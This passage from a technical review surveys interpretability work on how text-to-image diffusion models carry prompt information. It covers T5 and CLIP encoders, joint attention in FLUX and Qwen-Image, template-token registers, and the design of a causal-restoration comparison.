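LocoEdit changes how the chosen layers respond to the vector at the last subject token. Basu and colleagues attribute LocoEdit's failure to T5's two-way attention, because tokens after the subject also hold essential information about the subject. This explanation is incomplete, since later tokens can hold such information in CLIP too. Two-way attention also lets earlier tokens, such as "house", hold this information.

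*Padding Tone* also suggests that the missing information is not in T5's padding. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a frozen T5 encoder together with CLIP, and replacing their padding vectors at the encoder's output barely changed the images (a KID of 0.01 for each). DeepFloyd was not among the models tested, but if its T5 behaves similarly, the information the edit misses is mostly at other words in the prompt or at the end-of-text token.

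An invented example shows why those words are difficult to include in the edit. Let $h$ be the vector for "house" in an ordinary prompt, and let $h + s$ be its vector in the Van Gogh prompt, where $s$ is the style information it has absorbed. An edit aimed only at "Gogh" changes the response to $h + s$ only as far as $h + s$ overlaps with the vector for "Gogh", so "house" may still pass the style to the image.

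The editor could add $h + s$ as another key. But suppose $h$ has length 3, $s$ has length 1, and they are at right angles. With a very small $\lambda$, the closed-form edit would move the response to the ordinary word by

$$\frac{h \cdot (h+s)}{\|h+s\|^2} = \frac{9}{10}$$

as much as it moves the response to the styled one. Every prompt about a house would then lose a style it never had. Protecting $h$ explicitly would reduce the damage, but the editor would have to do this for every word that might appear near the artist's name.

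It is less obvious why the same method works with CLIP, where the end-of-text vector also contains the style. This vector may overlap with the vector at "Gogh" enough for the edit to change the response to both. Among the models that use CLIP, the edits reduced the CLIPScore for style most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, and less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL.

### Diffusion transformers

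Most recent open image generators have no U-Net. They use a diffusion transformer, a stack of transformer blocks that processes the noisy image as a sequence of patches, or image tokens. Some, such as PixArt-α and SANA, still read the text through cross-attention. Others, including Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen-Image, put text and image tokens into one sequence and let them all attend to each other:

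$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{[Q_{text}, Q_{image}]\,[K_{text}, K_{image}]^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_{text}, V_{image}]$$

In a model with joint attention, the text tokens receive information from the image in every block, so a "text" activation depends on the image as well as the prompt, unlike the fixed text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* searched for the blocks where a subject's words have the most influence. For each block, the method multiplies the attention from image tokens to those words by the words' value vectors and measures the length of the result. It then gives the highest-scoring blocks a neutral prompt and checks whether the subject disappears from the image. In FLUX, this requires running the neutral prompt in parallel and copying its text vectors into those blocks, because the text vectors change as they pass through the model.

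Knowledge was highly concentrated in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In PixArt-α, changing the prompt in 4 of the 28 blocks was enough to disrupt about 80% of the artists' styles, but disrupting Picasso's typically took 6 to 8 blocks and Van Gogh's around 12. How concentrated the knowledge is therefore depends on the artist, even within one model and one attribute. Like LocoGen, the method finds where the words influence the image but doesn't examine the text encoder.

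### When the text matters

Restoring a layer at every denoising step does not show at which steps the text has its effect. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied this in *DifFRACT*, using FLUX.1[schnell], a version of FLUX that needs only four steps. They trained simpler networks, called transcoders, to imitate the MLPs in the first 16 blocks using a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then calculated how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one.

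For 20 image features, the share of contributions from the text side fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the fourth. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none. FLUX.1[dev] showed a similar shift. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text's share also fell but remained larger.

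So the subject is mostly in the image tokens by the later steps. If the U-Net behaves similarly, this supports the suspicion that many of its layers pass the restoration test because their stored activations contain a half-finished clean image.

Mazur and colleagues also found that information about an attribute can be located at words that don't name it. When the prompt asks for a white stop sign, FLUX often draws a red one. Suppressing the image feature for red corrected a minority of images, while also suppressing three text features that link objects such as stop signs to red corrected 26 to 30 of 30 images for each of three such prompts. Restoring or editing only the word "white" would miss those associations. The study does not cover the text encoder or FLUX's last 38 blocks, so it cannot show whether the link between stop signs and red begins in the encoder.

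### Where the prompt goes in Qwen-Image and FLUX.2

Qwen-Image uses a vision-language model as its encoder. Because such models take input formatted as a conversation, the software wraps each prompt in a fixed chat template, and five template tokens remain after the prompt when the text reaches the denoiser. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what these tokens do.

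At the encoder's output, the template tokens hold little information about the prompt. Li and colleagues averaged these tokens' outputs over 100 prompts and substituted the average in 40 new prompts. The images usually stayed the same, with a median similarity of 0.99, although a few changed drastically. Inside the denoiser, however, 76% of the attention that image tokens gave to text went to the template tokens, on a set of short prompts.

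To find out how the template tokens get information about an apple, Li and colleagues cut off parts of those tokens' attention. The apple stayed largely intact when the template tokens couldn't attend to the prompt, but it disappeared within two blocks when they couldn't attend to the image tokens. The researchers conclude that information from the prompt enters the image tokens in the first block, and that the template tokens copy the information about the apple from the image tokens in the second.

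They describe the template tokens as registers that maintain the object's identity, but another of their experiments limits this claim. Copying the template tokens' queries, keys and values from a banana run into the apple run damaged the apple but didn't produce a banana. Copying those of the prompt tokens didn't produce one either. A banana appeared only when they copied whole attention heads, which include the image tokens. So the model needs the template tokens, but those tokens alone don't determine the object. These experiments used a single denoising step, and the head-copying result also held in FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo.

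*Padding Tone* found a similar effect in the first version of FLUX. The padding had almost no effect when researchers intervened at the encoder's output. When they instead intervened inside the denoiser, keeping the padding's normal activations and replacing those of the prompt tokens before every attention block, the images had a CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the originals, compared with 0.46 with clean padding throughout. The padding had therefore picked up visual information during generation.

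Text tokens in FLUX.2 can carry the colour and style of a user's reference image. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) gave the model reference images and editing instructions that did not name the property being tested. They copied the text tokens' activations from the middle of the denoiser into a new run with an empty prompt and no reference. The new image showed the reference's colour in 100% of cases and its style in 91.8%, but never a person's identity. When the team blocked text tokens from attending to the reference, the output usually lost its colour and style but kept the person's identity.

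### What a new comparison would need

Nobody seems to have published a layer-by-layer comparison of the encoder and the denoiser in FLUX, Qwen-Image or another current generator. *Padding Tone* comes closest, but in the encoder it changes only the final output. The tools are becoming easier to use; *DreamReader* (2026), for example, provides a common interface for intervening in the text encoder, U-Net, latents and decoder. The original procedure would still need several changes to work on these newer generators.

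- Every route for the prompt needs the same corruption. FLUX.1 receives vectors from T5 and also a summary vector from CLIP, which adjusts the computation in each block. If only T5 receives a corrupted prompt, CLIP can still supply part of the subject.
- The encoder test should restore each token position as well as each layer. The last subject token is a reasonable starting point, but restoring only that token could miss information at other words in a two-way encoder.
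- The denoiser test should restore text tokens and image tokens separately, then together. Joint attention processes both in the same layer, so copying the layer's whole output would not show which of them carried the subject.
- Restorations of text tokens must be repeated at each denoising step, because the model starts again from the encoder's output each time. Ge and colleagues had to do this in FLUX.2. Restoring at only some steps would also show when a layer matters.

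The hardest problem is where to get the clean activations. In a joint-attention model, a text token's activation from a clean run may already contain information about the partly generated Van Gogh image, just as a U-Net activation does. The extra pass suggested for the U-Net, using the clean prompt and the corrupted run's current image, would also avoid the problem here.

The size of the copied activations matters too. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) transfers attributes from one generated image to another by copying a few channels with unusually large values in a diffusion transformer. A whole layer might pass the restoration test because of those few channels.

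Qwen-Image would be a good model to test first. Its encoder is a single language model with one-way attention, and the tokens after the prompt hold little information at the encoder's output. If restoring one early layer at the last subject token brought the image back, the pattern would not require CLIP. If restoring any one layer failed to bring it back, neither a second encoder nor two-way attention could explain the failure.
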